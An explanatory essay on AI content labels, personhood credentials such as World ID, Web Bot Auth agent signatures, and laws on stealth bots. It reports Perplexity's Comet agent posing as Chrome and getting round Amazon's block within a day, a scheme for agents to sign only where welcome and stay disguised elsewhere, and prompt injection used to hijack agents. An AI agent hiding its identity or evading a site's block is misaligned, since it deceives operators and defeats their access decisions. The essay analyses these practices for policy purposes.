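| Share of all content that is AI-generated | 33% of AI content has a label | 61% has a label | 95% has a label |
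| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 40% | 28% | 5% |
| 90% | 86% | 78% | 31% |

When only a tenth of content comes from AI, people who assume that unlabelled content is human are usually right, even if labelling is poor. When nine-tenths comes from AI, they are wrong nearly four times in five if 61% of AI content is labelled, and almost a third of the time if 95% is. If people get used to making this assumption while AI content is scarce, the habit could become dangerous as AI content spreads, even if labels work as well as before.

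A label also becomes less useful as a warning if nearly everything in a feed carries one, because it no longer helps people decide what to look at more closely. People may stop minding labels too. Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written Airbnb profiles and told some of them that an AI had written the text. This lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. If people come to expect AI everywhere, honest senders might lose less by labelling, but the label would do less to make recipients careful. Höltervennhoff and colleagues expect that people's reactions could change within a few years as AI images become normal.

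Most ordinary work will also fall between "human" and "AI". One content producer whom LeeYouk interviewed had used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout, but hadn't disclosed it for fear that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI info" after people complained that it had wrongly flagged their pictures. The Commission's guidelines require providers to mark text that an AI has summarised or rewritten in a different style, but not text whose grammar it has corrected. As more people let software rewrite their emails, more of the text that honest people send will carry an AI mark.

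Once most content carries AI labels, it could take less work to label the human-made content instead. When Pennycook and colleagues put "verified" labels on some headlines and warnings on others, the implied truth effect disappeared, because people no longer had to guess what an unmarked headline meant. YouTube has begun showing a similar label, "Captured with a camera", on videos whose signed records confirm it.

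## Can honest people prove that they are human instead?

The "Captured with a camera" label relies on people with genuine videos to prove that the videos are real, which they want viewers to know. The same approach could work for accounts. A personhood credential lets someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. Most people benefit from being recognised as human, so they have a reason to get one.

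Websites have long used CAPTCHA puzzles as a weaker proof that visitors are human, but bots can now solve them. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a program that passes every challenge of one common type in no more attempts than a person needs.

### How a personhood credential works

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a system for proving that someone is human would need. The design assumes that AI can't turn up in person or break well-made cryptography. Suppose Leila wants an account on a dating site that accepts these credentials.

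1. Leila enrols with an issuer, which could be a government, a charity or a company. The issuer checks that she is a real person and that it hasn't already given her a credential. It can rely on an identity document, on a body measurement such as an iris scan, or on people it already trusts who vouch for her. Vouching is the weakest check, because someone with two separate circles of friends might enrol twice.
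2. Her phone creates a secret key and a matching public key, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid ones. The issuer can record that Leila has used her passport to enrol without recording which key is hers.
3. When the dating site asks for proof, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the site that she holds the secret key to some entry on the list, without showing which entry.
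4. Her phone also combines her credential with the site's name to produce a number, which cryptographers call a nullifier. Her credential always produces the same number on that site, so the site can refuse her a second account. It produces a different number on every other site, so sites can't compare records to follow her around.
5. The credential expires after a while, or Leila has to show again that she is its rightful holder. This limits how long a thief or buyer could use it.

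The site learns only that Leila is a person who doesn't yet have an account there, and the issuer never learns that she joined. Such a credential would help the anonymous critic in Lamo and Calo's example, who could show a prosecutor, without giving a name, that a human runs the account.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each of which gives a person at most one credential. A site that accepts credentials from three issuers would allow each person up to three accounts. A single issuer would limit each person to one account, but anyone who distrusted that issuer would have no alternative.

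### World ID, state wallets and platform checks

The largest system is World ID, from a company co-founded by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. Users visit an Orb, a device that photographs their eyes and face. The company says the Orb turns the pictures into an iris code, checks that the person has never enrolled before, sends the encrypted images to the user's phone and deletes its own copies (Forrester, *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*). Apps can also accept a selfie or a government document as weaker evidence (Axios, *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, 2026).

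World ID had about 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and 13 million in June 2025. By July 2026, Orbs had verified more than 18 million people, according to Eightco (2026), which has invested in the project. More than 39 million had joined the wider network, so roughly half had never visited an Orb. Axios reported that only about 1.1 million users were in North America. Tinder is extending a World ID pilot from Japan to the United States, Zoom plans to use it on video calls, and Docusign is testing it for signatures. The World Foundation raised $52 million in July to expand into such services, according to *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026).

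If an American dating site adopted World ID today, hardly any of its honest users would therefore have one. In the hundred-account example, even giving credentials to half the humans did not affect the deceivers.

Governments could reach far more people. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026, so it is too early to judge take-up. Each wallet holds a state-signed identity record that is unique to one person within that country. A European Commission discussion paper accepts that proof of holding this record would be enough to indicate that someone is human, as long as there is a limit on how often people can reuse it.

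However, as Porcelli explains, the wallets don't yet work as personhood credentials. Sites that see the plain record can recognise the same person elsewhere, and any site that asks a wallet for it has to register with the authorities. The wallet can give its owner a separate pseudonym for each site, but owners can delete a pseudonym and get another, so a site can't limit them to one account. Porcelli proposes that a single registered issuer check the wallet and give each person a limited number of anonymous tokens to use at ordinary websites. The sites wouldn't need to register, but people could get around the token limit until wallets restricted each person to one pseudonym.

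Most platforms still rely on cruder checks. Many ask for a phone number, some charge a subscription, and some ask for a selfie with an identity document. Apple devices can use anonymous tokens to skip CAPTCHAs, but these show only that the device is genuine. Adler and colleagues point out that fraudsters can get virtual phone numbers in bulk, and that AI can fake the selfie and the document. Biometric Update reported in January 2026 that criminals could also buy a scan of a real person's identity document with a matching selfie for about the price of a takeaway.

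### Photographs that carry their own proof

C2PA records, the signed metadata described earlier, can also show that a camera took a picture. Some Sony cameras and the phone app Truepic sign the photographs they take. As with a personhood credential, the honest party provides the proof.

Removing a camera's signature from a genuine photograph only makes it look more doubtful, whereas removing an "AI-generated" mark from a fake makes it look more genuine. Adler and colleagues suggest that viewers may in time learn to be sceptical of pictures without a camera signature.

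Treating photographs without a record of their origin as fake would be unfair to many photographers for now. Some websites strip metadata from every image to protect their users' privacy, most existing cameras don't sign their images, and California won't require new cameras to offer a way to mark photographs until 2028. A missing record is weak evidence of fakery until most genuine photographs have one.

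The record also shows only where a file came from. Someone could use a signing camera to photograph an AI-generated image on a screen, or claim that a real photograph shows a different event. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, add that a C2PA record doesn't establish what a human contributed to a work. For work that mixes human and AI effort, they want records that state who made the final decisions, who is liable, and which stages were synthetic. A separate group is adding identity statements to C2PA records, and a photographer might one day attach a personhood credential to a picture without giving a name.

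### When a mark separates humans from impostors

McGurk and Khachaturov also give a condition for when a "human-made" mark is informative. It depends on the premium, meaning the extra that buyers pay for work they believe a human made. The mark separates the two kinds of seller if

cost to a human < premium < cost to an impostor.

Suppose buyers pay $40 more for an illustration marked as made by a person, and documenting the work costs a human illustrator $10. If a false claim would cost an AI seller $60 in expected fines and lost reputation, only humans will use the mark. If AI gets better at imitating human work and that cost falls to $30, both kinds of seller will use the mark, and it will no longer help buyers tell them apart.

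McGurk and Khachaturov expect AI to make the condition harder to meet. As synthetic work becomes common, the premium for human work should rise, which gives impostors more to gain, while better mimicry makes false claims cheaper. Verification has to improve fast enough to keep the impostor's cost above the premium. They also argue that the condition holds partly by logic, because a human mark on an AI product is necessarily false. But this doesn't protect buyers, since a false mark earns the premium until somebody exposes it.

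Honest people and impostors may also gain very different amounts from a credential on an online account. An honest person might value a credential on a dating site at $20, while a scammer might make $200 from a profile that carries one. Faking the credential would then have to cost more than $200 to deter the scammer. A credential that costs $50 to fake could therefore fail on the dating site but protect a recipe forum, where an impostor has little to gain.

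Stronger proof usually takes more effort from honest people too. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models job applicants who use AI to write their letters. AI makes it easier for weak applicants to imitate strong ones, so strong applicants have to write more impressive letters to stand out. This extra effort can outweigh the time that AI saves, even if employers still correctly tell strong applicants from weak ones. In the model, strong applicants do better if they start with evidence that AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. A visit to an Orb is similar because it is harder to fake than a selfie, but it also takes longer, so fewer people will bother if they have little to gain.

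### Lending, renting, theft and coercion

An impostor doesn't have to forge a credential if they can use a real person's. Suppose a forgery costs $500 and a fake dating profile earns $200 before the site removes it. A scammer would lose $300 by forging a credential for that profile, but would make $175 by renting a real one for $25.

People may be able to borrow credentials for free. *zk-X509* (2026), a proposal for building anonymous credentials from existing digital certificates, concedes that no cryptography can stop willing holders from lending them. Holders may be more careful if they are legally responsible for what others do with the credential. Locking the key inside a smart card also helps, because the borrower then needs the card or the holder's continued help. Few people have enough friends willing to lend them the credentials needed for a large fraud.

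Renting can supply far more. Idena, an early personhood system, asked users to solve tests online at the same moment so that nobody could take two at once. Hidden operators gathered many users into groups and, at best, paid them to hand over their keys. Research that Porcelli cites found that 23 entities held roughly 40% or more of all accounts in May 2022. He also cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents offer people paid tasks, some of which involve credential fraud or getting past login checks. The median payment was $25.

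A limit of one account per site should make renting more expensive, because people who rent out their one account on a site can't use the site themselves. But someone who would never join a dating site loses nothing by renting out their account there, so the price could stay low.

The privacy protections also make renting harder to catch. If a gang rents a thousand credentials, the issuer can't see where they are used, and each site sees what look like a thousand unrelated people. Porcelli describes two possible deterrents. One reveals a token's owner if the token is used too many times, and the other makes selling risky by letting the buyer steal the seller's secret. Neither is part of a standard yet.

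In 2023, Biometric Update relayed a report that fraudsters were also selling iris scans from Cambodia for less than $30. It was unclear whether the scans were genuine or whether anyone had used them to enroll. Worldcoin, as World was then known, denied having a problem with black-market scans but said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud.

A stolen credential is less useful to a thief if its owner can cancel it quickly. But Adler and colleagues note that if people can easily cancel a credential and get another, some will collect several. An issuer that keeps no link between people and their keys also can't tell which key to cancel. Short expiry dates partly avoid these problems, but honest holders then have to renew more often.

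An impostor who coerces people may get their credentials for almost nothing. The scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied hold trafficked workers, and a boss could order each of them to enrol with their own irises, then take over the accounts. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could control access to the enrolment devices, and so control its citizens' credentials, which it might use for propaganda.

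Repeated face checks can make credentials harder to lend or steal. According to *BioBind* (2026), a paper on biometric credentials, World has drafted specifications that require a fresh match with the enrolled person's face for each use of a credential. This could reduce privacy, because the draft design does the matching on a protected cloud server that sees the raw images, whereas World's existing face check runs on the user's own phone. The new check would stop a thief who has only the phone, but not a holder who shows their face for money or under coercion.

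### A person behind the account may not write the messages

Even if nobody sells or steals credentials, they prove only that a person verified an account. Leila could verify her dating profile and then let an AI agent write every message. Her matches would see valid proof that she is human but still be talking to a bot. The letting agency could do the same by having an employee verify the account "Anna" uses to write to tenants.

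Adler and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Porcelli builds it into his design. He lets people delegate browsing to software as long as it stays within their quota. A site could forbid delegation on verified accounts, but it would have to detect the bots in some other way, such as by noticing that an account is active at every hour of the day.

A credential might make deception more convincing. In the labelling experiments, some participants treated a missing AI label as a sign that a claim was true. Users could similarly read "verified human" as "a human wrote this" or "this person is honest". But a scam worker who pastes ChatGPT's replies into a chat would qualify for the badge, as would one who writes the lies personally. Platforms could reduce the risk with a label that describes exactly what they have checked, such as "one account per person".

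### How a credential limits deceivers

A credential can limit how many accounts one deceiver runs, even though it can't show who wrote a message. On a site that allows one account per person, the seller of worthless investments who runs fifty fake profiles would need fifty credentials. These would cost $1,250 at $25 each, and the seller would have to replace any that were banned, because the site would recognise and refuse them.

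Bans then cost fraudsters more. In the earlier sales example, a new account cost $2, so the site had to remove the average account before its fourth conversation to make the scheme lose money. If a new account required a $25 credential, the site would only have to remove it before the fiftieth.

The cap matters most when deceivers depend on posting in large numbers. In 2017, bots filed nearly 18 million comments when the Federal Communications Commission asked for public comment on net neutrality. Under a limit of one comment per credential, a campaign of that size would have needed about as many people as World has ever verified with an Orb. Labels on AI content wouldn't limit numbers this way, because bots can repost real people's opinions without generating any content. Adler and colleagues therefore argue that credentials and labels work best together.

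An AI agent can still do a lot of harm with one account. If the site allowed it, that account could write to 2,000 strangers a day, as many as 50 accounts writing to 40 each. So the site also has to limit how many strangers each account may contact. Such limits already exist, but without credentials a deceiver can get round them by opening more accounts.

In Porcelli's design, the cap on how many visitors one person can appear as on a site is the sum of the limits set by the issuers that site accepts. If a site accepts three issuers that allow five tokens each, one person can appear as fifteen visitors. One dishonest issuer that hands out unlimited tokens breaks the cap on every site that trusts it, until those sites drop it.

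### What credentials cost honest people

The first drawback is the loss of privacy, especially when enrolment requires a body scan. Spain and Hong Kong had banned World's scans by June 2025, and Germany and Argentina had investigated them, according to Fortune (2025). Some restrictions elsewhere have since ended. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects to paying poor people for their scans. It quotes a bus terminal worker in Nairobi who had heard there was money to be made and said, "Right now life isn't easy." The company replies that it stores no personal or biometric data and that the information stays on the user's phone.

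Adler and colleagues reply that personhood credentials don't have to use biometrics, and that without them websites may demand far more personal information. This is already happening with age checks. Research that Porcelli cites found that in American states that require these checks, one provider serves over 60% of the sites that verify users, and it often asks for face photographs and government documents. A credential that replaced such checks would improve privacy. But if sites that now ask for nothing started asking for a credential, their users would have to trust an issuer with information that nobody held before. Sites could also still track visitors by other means, such as their network address.

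Some people can't get a credential. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep one. The EU wallet requires a suitable personal device and an identity record from a member state, so it excludes most people outside the EU. World's app is available in more than 150 countries, but its strongest proof requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

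Different issuers can accept different evidence. Almost everyone has irises or fingerprints, so a biometric issuer could serve people whom governments haven't documented. Sites could also ask for the credential only for extra features. That would protect people who don't have one, but it would give everyone else less reason to get one, so a missing credential would be only weak evidence that an account is a bot.

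Issuers and sites would also gain power. An issuer could refuse someone, change its rules or secretly create credentials for its own use. A state that revoked a person's wallet record would cut off their supply of tokens, although under Porcelli's design they could keep using the ones they had until those expired. Someone banned from a site by mistake could no longer return with a new account. Adler and colleagues recommend competing issuers, outside audits, published code and clear rules that users can read in advance. McGurk and Khachaturov worry that a freelancer who left a platform that verifies human workers might lose the record that earned the premium. They want workers to be able to take that record with them, and want it to confirm the human role without continuous monitoring.

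A well-designed credential hides its holder's name, so it threatens anonymity less than an identity check does. But few people can verify the cryptography themselves, and those who doubt it may stop saying anything risky. A hostile government could also deny credentials to its critics. Issuers outside its control could help if critics could reach them safely.

The hardest problem to avoid is suspicion of people without credentials. Adler and colleagues warn that readers may discount these people or even call their posts disinformation. Better design can't remove this problem, because a credential helps recipients only if they put less trust in accounts without one. In the hundred-account example, credentials worked when nine in ten humans had them, but recipients then ignored the seven humans who didn't.

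Adler and colleagues reply that as AI becomes harder to recognise, people may start to distrust every stranger, and a credential would at least let honest people show that they are human. They give the example of Bob, who can no longer speak fluently after a medical incident and now talks on the phone through an AI copy of his voice. Companies that screen out AI callers keep mistaking him for a scammer, and a credential could show them that a real person is calling.

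## Can honest agents be verified so that anonymous ones stand out?

A personhood credential shows that a real person verified an account. An honest AI agent can instead prove to a website which agent it is. If most agents did this, sites could be more suspicious of those that didn't. But a site that recognises an agent can also block it, which led to a lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity in 2025.

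### A name that anyone can type

When a browser or bot requests a web page, it sends a user-agent string, a line of text naming the software. Nothing guarantees that the name is true, so a crawler can send the name of Google's crawler or an ordinary browser.

Even honest software sends misleading names. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, explains that Chrome's identifying string also contains the words "Mozilla" and "Safari". Some websites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise, so new browsers have copied the names of older ones. Brave and Vivaldi, two smaller browsers, often send Chrome's string for the same reason.

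Sites can also check whether a request's internet address is on a list published by the bot's operator. This is harder to fake, but many agents run on rented cloud servers, where it may be unclear who is using an address. Buying dedicated addresses is expensive.

A site can use robots.txt, a public file, to list which crawlers may read which pages. A newspaper might allow Google's crawler and ask an AI company's to stay out. The file is only a request, and a crawler that ignores it can still fetch the pages. It also lists crawlers by name, so one that calls itself Chrome isn't on the list. It is therefore hard to count how often crawlers disobey, because some pass for people.

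Some firms sell this kind of disguise. Google and Reddit are suing SerpApi, which collects search results for other companies. According to the complaint that Educated Guesswork quotes, SerpApi advises customers to send fake user-agent strings and change addresses so their traffic looks like that of regular users.

### How an agent signs its requests

With Web Bot Auth, a firm's shopping agent visiting the mattress shop's website would identify itself with a cryptographic signature instead of a typed name, much as DKIM uses signatures for email. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the method. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks and unwanted bots, and Major works at Google.

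1. The firm creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key.
2. It publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a standard address on its own domain.
3. The agent uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers at least the shop's domain, the directory's address, and the times when the signature starts and expires.
4. The shop's server reads the directory and uses the public key to check the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later visits, or let a company such as Cloudflare do the checking.
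5. The shop decides whether to admit the agent, limit how many pages it can request, or block it.

The check can also end without an answer, for example if the directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat this as neither a pass nor a failure.

A valid signature shows that the sender holds a key published at that address. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether they are honest, or whether the shop allows the visit. Meunier and Major write that the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". A dishonest operator can also sign its requests, then switch to a new address after sites block the old one. As with email domains, an address is useful mainly because it can gain a reputation.

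A signature can also leak, and if it covers only the required minimum, anyone who sees it can reuse it on the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours, and agents can reduce the risk further by also signing the address of the page they are requesting.

### Who signs, and what happens to the rest

Companies have adopted Web Bot Auth although it is not yet a standard. OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's agent, and Google began signing some of its bots' requests in June 2026, according to the security firm CHEQ. Amazon's AgentCore Browser, a tool for building agents, signs requests by default. Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures for the websites they serve. In August 2026, Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* still described the protocol as niche on the open web. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of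 the internet's technical standards, adopted Meunier and Major's document in September, but it is still a draft.

Meta began signing a small share of requests from its Muse agent and one of its crawlers around 12 October, without announcing it, according to research by the security firm DataDome reported in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026).

Agents that sign their requests can get better treatment. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, announced in May 2026 that signed requests would qualify for higher limits and certain actions. Cloudflare began accepting signatures in its programme for verified bots on 1 July 2025, the same day it began blocking AI crawlers by default, according to Crawlbase, which sells web-crawling tools.

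Sites check unsigned visitors with older defences, such as examining the visitor's browser and behaviour, and may require it to solve a puzzle. Under the draft, a site can also refuse an unsigned request and ask the sender to try again with a signature. Loosemore (2026) recommends refusing any agent without a signature in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses. But he also warns that some agents work inside a customer's own browser, where the service may be unable to tell them from the customer.

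### Why unsigned visitors don't stand out

Meunier and Major write that a site learns nothing from a missing signature, not even whether the visitor is a bot. People's browsers don't sign requests either, so unsigned visitors include every human.

Bots make about 57.4% of requests for web pages, according to *Explaining verified bot* (Rijo, 2026). If a site has the same mix, about 574 of every 1,000 requests come from bots and 426 from people.

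| Share of bot requests with a signature | Unsigned requests | Chance that an unsigned request is from a bot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 57% |
| Half | 713 | 40% |
| Nine in ten | 483 | 12% |

Once many bots sign, a missing signature suggests a human. The more honest agents sign, the safer an unsigned one looks, as with labels on social networks. A hidden agent would stand out only if people's browsers also offered some proof. Educated Guesswork objects to systems that make browsers prove what software they are running, because sites could use them to block any software they disliked. Personhood credentials would avoid that problem, but few people have them.

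Signatures work better against impostors. Once Google's crawler signs every request, an unsigned visitor that claims to be Google's crawler is almost certainly lying. DMARC protects a bank's domain in the same way. This check doesn't work for a company that signs only some of its traffic, so a site couldn't yet reject unsigned visitors that claim to be Meta's agent. An impostor can also avoid the check by claiming to be an ordinary Chrome browser instead.

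A visitor that requests 50,000 pages in an hour is plainly a bot. If most well-run crawlers sign their requests, an unsigned crawler at that speed deserves more suspicion. Unraveling could happen among these obvious bots because they can't hide among people, as an agent that buys one mattress still can.

### When signing gets an agent blocked

An agent's operator will weigh what it gains from being recognised against the risk of a ban. Suppose an AI travel agent uses 100 booking sites. Without a signature identifying it, the agent gets into 70, and the other 30 stop it with puzzles or other defences. With a signature, it gets into every site that accepts AI agents and none that refuses them. If 20 sites refuse agents, signing gets it into 80, so the operator would sign, but if 40 refuse, signing gets it into only 60, and the operator would rather stay anonymous.

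The operator can do better than either by signing only where the agent is welcome. If 40 of 100 sites refuse agents, it signs at the other 60 and visits the 40 in disguise. If it gets past their defences as often as before, it reaches 28 of them, for a total of 88. Web Bot Auth allows this because it lets each client choose when to sign. The sites that most want to know about agents would then receive no signed visits from this one.

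### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an AI agent called the Assistant. A customer who is logged in to Amazon can ask it to find and buy something. The Assistant sends screenshots of the customer's browser to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so Amazon receives requests from the customer's own computer.

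The companies had already clashed over agents. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Amazon's lawyer wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) that Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store until the companies reached terms. In May 2025, Amazon changed its conditions of use to require agents to identify themselves in the user-agent string, according to the consultancy Canopy Management.

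Amazon noticed Comet's agent in August 2025, when Comet was sending Chrome's user-agent string. Kaba writes that Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got round the block. Kaba's letter of 31 October demanded that Perplexity identify Comet's agent in Amazon's store and respect Amazon's decisions about agents there.

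The second demand explains much of the resistance to the first. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. An honest user-agent string would have let Amazon enforce that decision with a simple filter.

Perplexity replied in a post called "Bullying is not innovation", arguing that the agent acts on its user's instructions and so has the same permissions as the user. On this view, Amazon was already dealing with the right party, its own customer. Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to suppress a rival that undermines its advertising and upselling.

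Amazon does have advertising revenue to lose. Sellers pay it to show their products high in search results, and an agent can skip those listings and pick whatever suits the customer. But Amazon also gave reasons that concern customers. Kaba's letter says that Comet may not choose the best price or delivery method and can't add an item to a delivery already on its way. It also cites reports that attackers could hijack the agent to steal data through prompt injection, which hides instructions in text or images that the AI model reads. Educated Guesswork accepts that the danger is real but doubts it explains the lawsuit, since ordinary browsers have security flaws too.

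Comet's agent is deceptive only in a limited sense. It passed as a human shopper to Amazon, but the customer knew about it, and the money and the order were real. If an otherwise honest agent with a paying customer wouldn't identify itself, a scammer's agent certainly won't.

### The Ninth Circuit lifts the injunction

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken both. She issued a preliminary injunction (a temporary order before trial) that barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the data they had collected, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the order on hold while Perplexity appealed.

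On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The hacking law punishes "whoever" gains access to a computer without permission, which the court read as meaning a person. It called the Assistant a tool and concluded that the customer had used it to access Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for using an AI browser, and wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

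Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the trial court.

The ruling is narrow. As McCarthy (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the judges wrote that they weren't setting up a legal regime for AI agents. They left other claims open and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Such terms can matter. For example, a company called hiQ won an appeals ruling that copying public LinkedIn pages wasn't hacking, but a judge later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a permanent ban and $500,000 in damages.

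### What the case does to the incentive to identify

For now, the ruling makes hiding less risky for agents like Comet's. Hiding gives Perplexity access to one of the world's largest shops, and the company no longer seems to face a penalty under hacking laws. Comet's customers chose the agent themselves, so they have little reason to feel deceived. Amazon could act against customers who break its terms, but it won't be keen to sue its own shoppers.

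The court's reasoning may also influence how firms build agents. Ropes & Gray advises that when an agent runs on its maker's servers and contacts a website directly, the maker might be treated as accessing the website itself, so this design carries more legal risk than an agent inside a customer's browser. Requests from agents on the maker's servers are also the easiest to sign, because the private key never has to leave those servers. A browser agent would need either a key on the customer's computer, where someone could copy it, or a signature from the maker's servers for each request. So the law currently favours the design that is harder to verify and easier to mistake for a person.

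Shops such as Amazon also have a reason to admit agents that identify themselves. If a shop blocks them all, the only agents left will be those that hide, and the shop will have to keep hunting for them. Kaba complained of this expense in the letter. Shopify's higher limits for signed requests instead give agents a reason to identify themselves.

A site might be more willing to admit a signed agent if it could block one bad user without blocking everyone else. But a signature normally identifies the company, because Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individual people, which would allow tracking. Thousands of customers may therefore share one signature. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this problem. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports a proposed remedy called a Hashed User ID, a scrambled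 code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. If the code stays the same for long, though, it could make some tracking possible.

Sites can also protect themselves without knowing whether a visitor is an agent. Loosemore suggests safeguards on the action itself, such as capping spending, asking the account holder to confirm an unusual purchase, sending a receipt and providing a way to undo the order. These would reduce the harm from a hijacked agent on Amazon whether or not it had identified itself, but they wouldn't address Amazon's loss of advertising.

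### Could Article 50 require agents to sign?

A legal duty could replace the missing incentive. *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, from the research organisation GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI), argues that the EU AI Act probably already contains one. GovAI published it before the Act's transparency rules took effect, and proposed wording for the code of practice.

The argument starts from the duty in Article 50 to mark what AI systems produce. An agent's web requests and clicks, including an online payment, can plausibly count as outputs. Marking them would serve the article's purpose, because people can mistake an agent's likes and shares for human opinion. Marking is also feasible, because a request can carry extra data that the user never sees.

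GovAI also argues that the labels must be verifiable, so that a recipient can check who made a label and whether anyone has altered it. Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. A user-agent string would hardly qualify, since anyone can type one, but a signature like Web Bot Auth's comes much closer.

On this reading, the duty would fall on providers, who could build the mark into every request a hosted agent sends. An operator who hired 10,000 agents to like a candidate's posts couldn't simply leave it out, and the social network could drop those likes from its count. That would address inflated counts, which California's bot law doesn't. An operator running an open-weight model privately could still leave the mark out.

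A court might decide that an agent's clicks are not "output" under Article 50(2), which covers synthetic audio, images, video and text. The notice duty in Article 50(1) doesn't settle the matter either, because it protects people who deal with an AI system, and an agent shopping on Amazon deals mostly with a server. GovAI also cautions that even if every action carried a label, people might ignore the labels, or learn little from them once AI produces most of what is online.

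### A ban on stealth bots

U.S. Representatives Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, H.R. 9915, on 23 July 2026. The bill counts a bot as a stealth bot if it visits a site without first disclosing its identity and purpose, for example by using a false user-agent string. The operator would also have to disclose how it might use the content, such as for search or training AI models.

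Brown (2026) explains in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* that the bill has two bans. One forbids using a stealth bot in a way that is reasonably likely to damage or burden a site's technical or commercial operation. The other forbids intentionally disguising a bot as a human user in connection with a generative AI model or service, even if the site is not harmed. Comet's use of Chrome's name might well fall under the second ban, although Perplexity could reply that many browsers send that name.

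Under Lee's bill, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could seek civil penalties, according to Ripon Advance's *Lee's bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots* (2026). The bill's supporters are mostly publishers, including The New York Times, Condé Nast and News Corp, along with Reddit. Lee argued that website operators too often don't know who is visiting or whether automated tools are collecting their content under false pretences. The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and had gone no further by 23 September.

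New York's legislature passed a narrower bill on 5 June 2026, but the governor had not signed it by mid-October. It would protect only news sites, and the state attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026) in *Web Scraping Digest*. Most of the spam laws failed because senders were hard to find. The bill addresses this problem by letting a news publisher get a subpoena, before filing any lawsuit, that orders an internet provider to identify a suspected crawler's operator. Such subpoenas could also unmask people who had done nothing wrong.

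The main objection to such bans is that some useful tools work only if they are unannounced. For example, a reporter who suspects that a shop charges people in poorer districts more can send automated requests that appear to come from different places and compare the prices. If each request named her newspaper and the study's purpose, the shop could show her the same price every time. Re:Create, a group that campaigns on copyright, has raised this objection on behalf of journalists. Brown extends it to security researchers, who look for weaknesses in sites, and lawyers who collect evidence.

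The first ban leaves some room for such work, because a few hundred price checks wouldn't burden a large shop's servers. But the bill also mentions commercial operation, and a shop that lost customers after the story came out might claim that the reporter's bot had harmed it. The second ban leaves less room, because the reporter could break it without harming the site if she used an AI agent that posed as an ordinary shopper.

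An exemption for research and journalism would help, but lawmakers would have to define who qualifies, and scrapers would try to fit the definition. Alternatively, the law could let auditors identify themselves to a regulator or another trusted body instead of the site they are testing. A scraper that already sends false names from rented home internet addresses could break the new law in the same way, and the authorities would still have to find it.
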